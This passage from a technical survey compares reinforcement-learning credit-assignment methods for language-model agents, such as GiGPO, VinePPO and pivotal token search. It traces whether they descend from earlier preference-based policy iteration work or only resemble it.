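GiGPO shares EPMC's weakness of depending on repeated states. More than 65% of the distinct states in the household tasks occurred at least twice, partly because inexperienced agents often went in circles. Feng and colleagues suggest grouping similar states in more complex environments, but states that look alike can require different actions. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives the example of an agent that visits the same countertop twice with empty hands. On one visit, it has already moved an object it needed, so it has less to do. Comparing the two visits credits the action it takes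 on that visit with the earlier progress.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) also uses repeated states, but turns them into preference pairs for DPO. If two attempts by a web agent reach the same page and a checker approves only one of their next actions, that action is labeled as preferred. The checker evaluates the action directly, so there is no need to infer the action's quality from the outcome.

### Descent or resemblance

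Preference-based Monte Carlo tree search builds directly on PBPI. Two of its three authors had worked on the earlier methods, and the paper cites the 2012 article. In language model training, the phi-4 report and the papers on VinePPO and GiGPO cite none of the 2011–2013 papers on PBPI and EPMC, and their similar ideas appear to have arisen independently.

The phi-4 report relates pivotal token search to earlier methods that used rollouts to train models for scoring reasoning steps. Xie and colleagues name AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as their inspiration, and Feng and colleagues built on GRPO. For VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues point to the "vine" version of trust region policy optimization (2015), which runs several rollouts from intermediate states. The paper that introduced trust region policy optimization credits earlier work on policy iteration, including Lagoudakis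 and Parr's 2003 method. VinePPO and PBPI therefore both trace back to this earlier work, but VinePPO isn't derived from PBPI.

PBPI is also indirectly connected to language model training through research on human feedback. Christiano and colleagues cited the 2012 article, and later work on language models built on their research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2013 paper on policy iteration. But these citations concern learning from preferences in general and don't show that anyone took PBPI's idea of comparing rollouts.

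The reasons for using comparisons differ as well. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to learn where numerical rewards were unavailable or arbitrary. Pivotal token search, VinePPO and GiGPO use tasks in which a program can check success and give it a numerical score. Their main problem is credit assignment, and none of them needs human judgements of individual steps.

One of PBPI's original concerns, that some options are tied or incomparable, also arises in training on whole responses. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pairs* that forcing such responses into a total order can teach a model false distinctions. They arrange the responses to each prompt in a graph and, like PBPI, train only on pairs with a clear preference.
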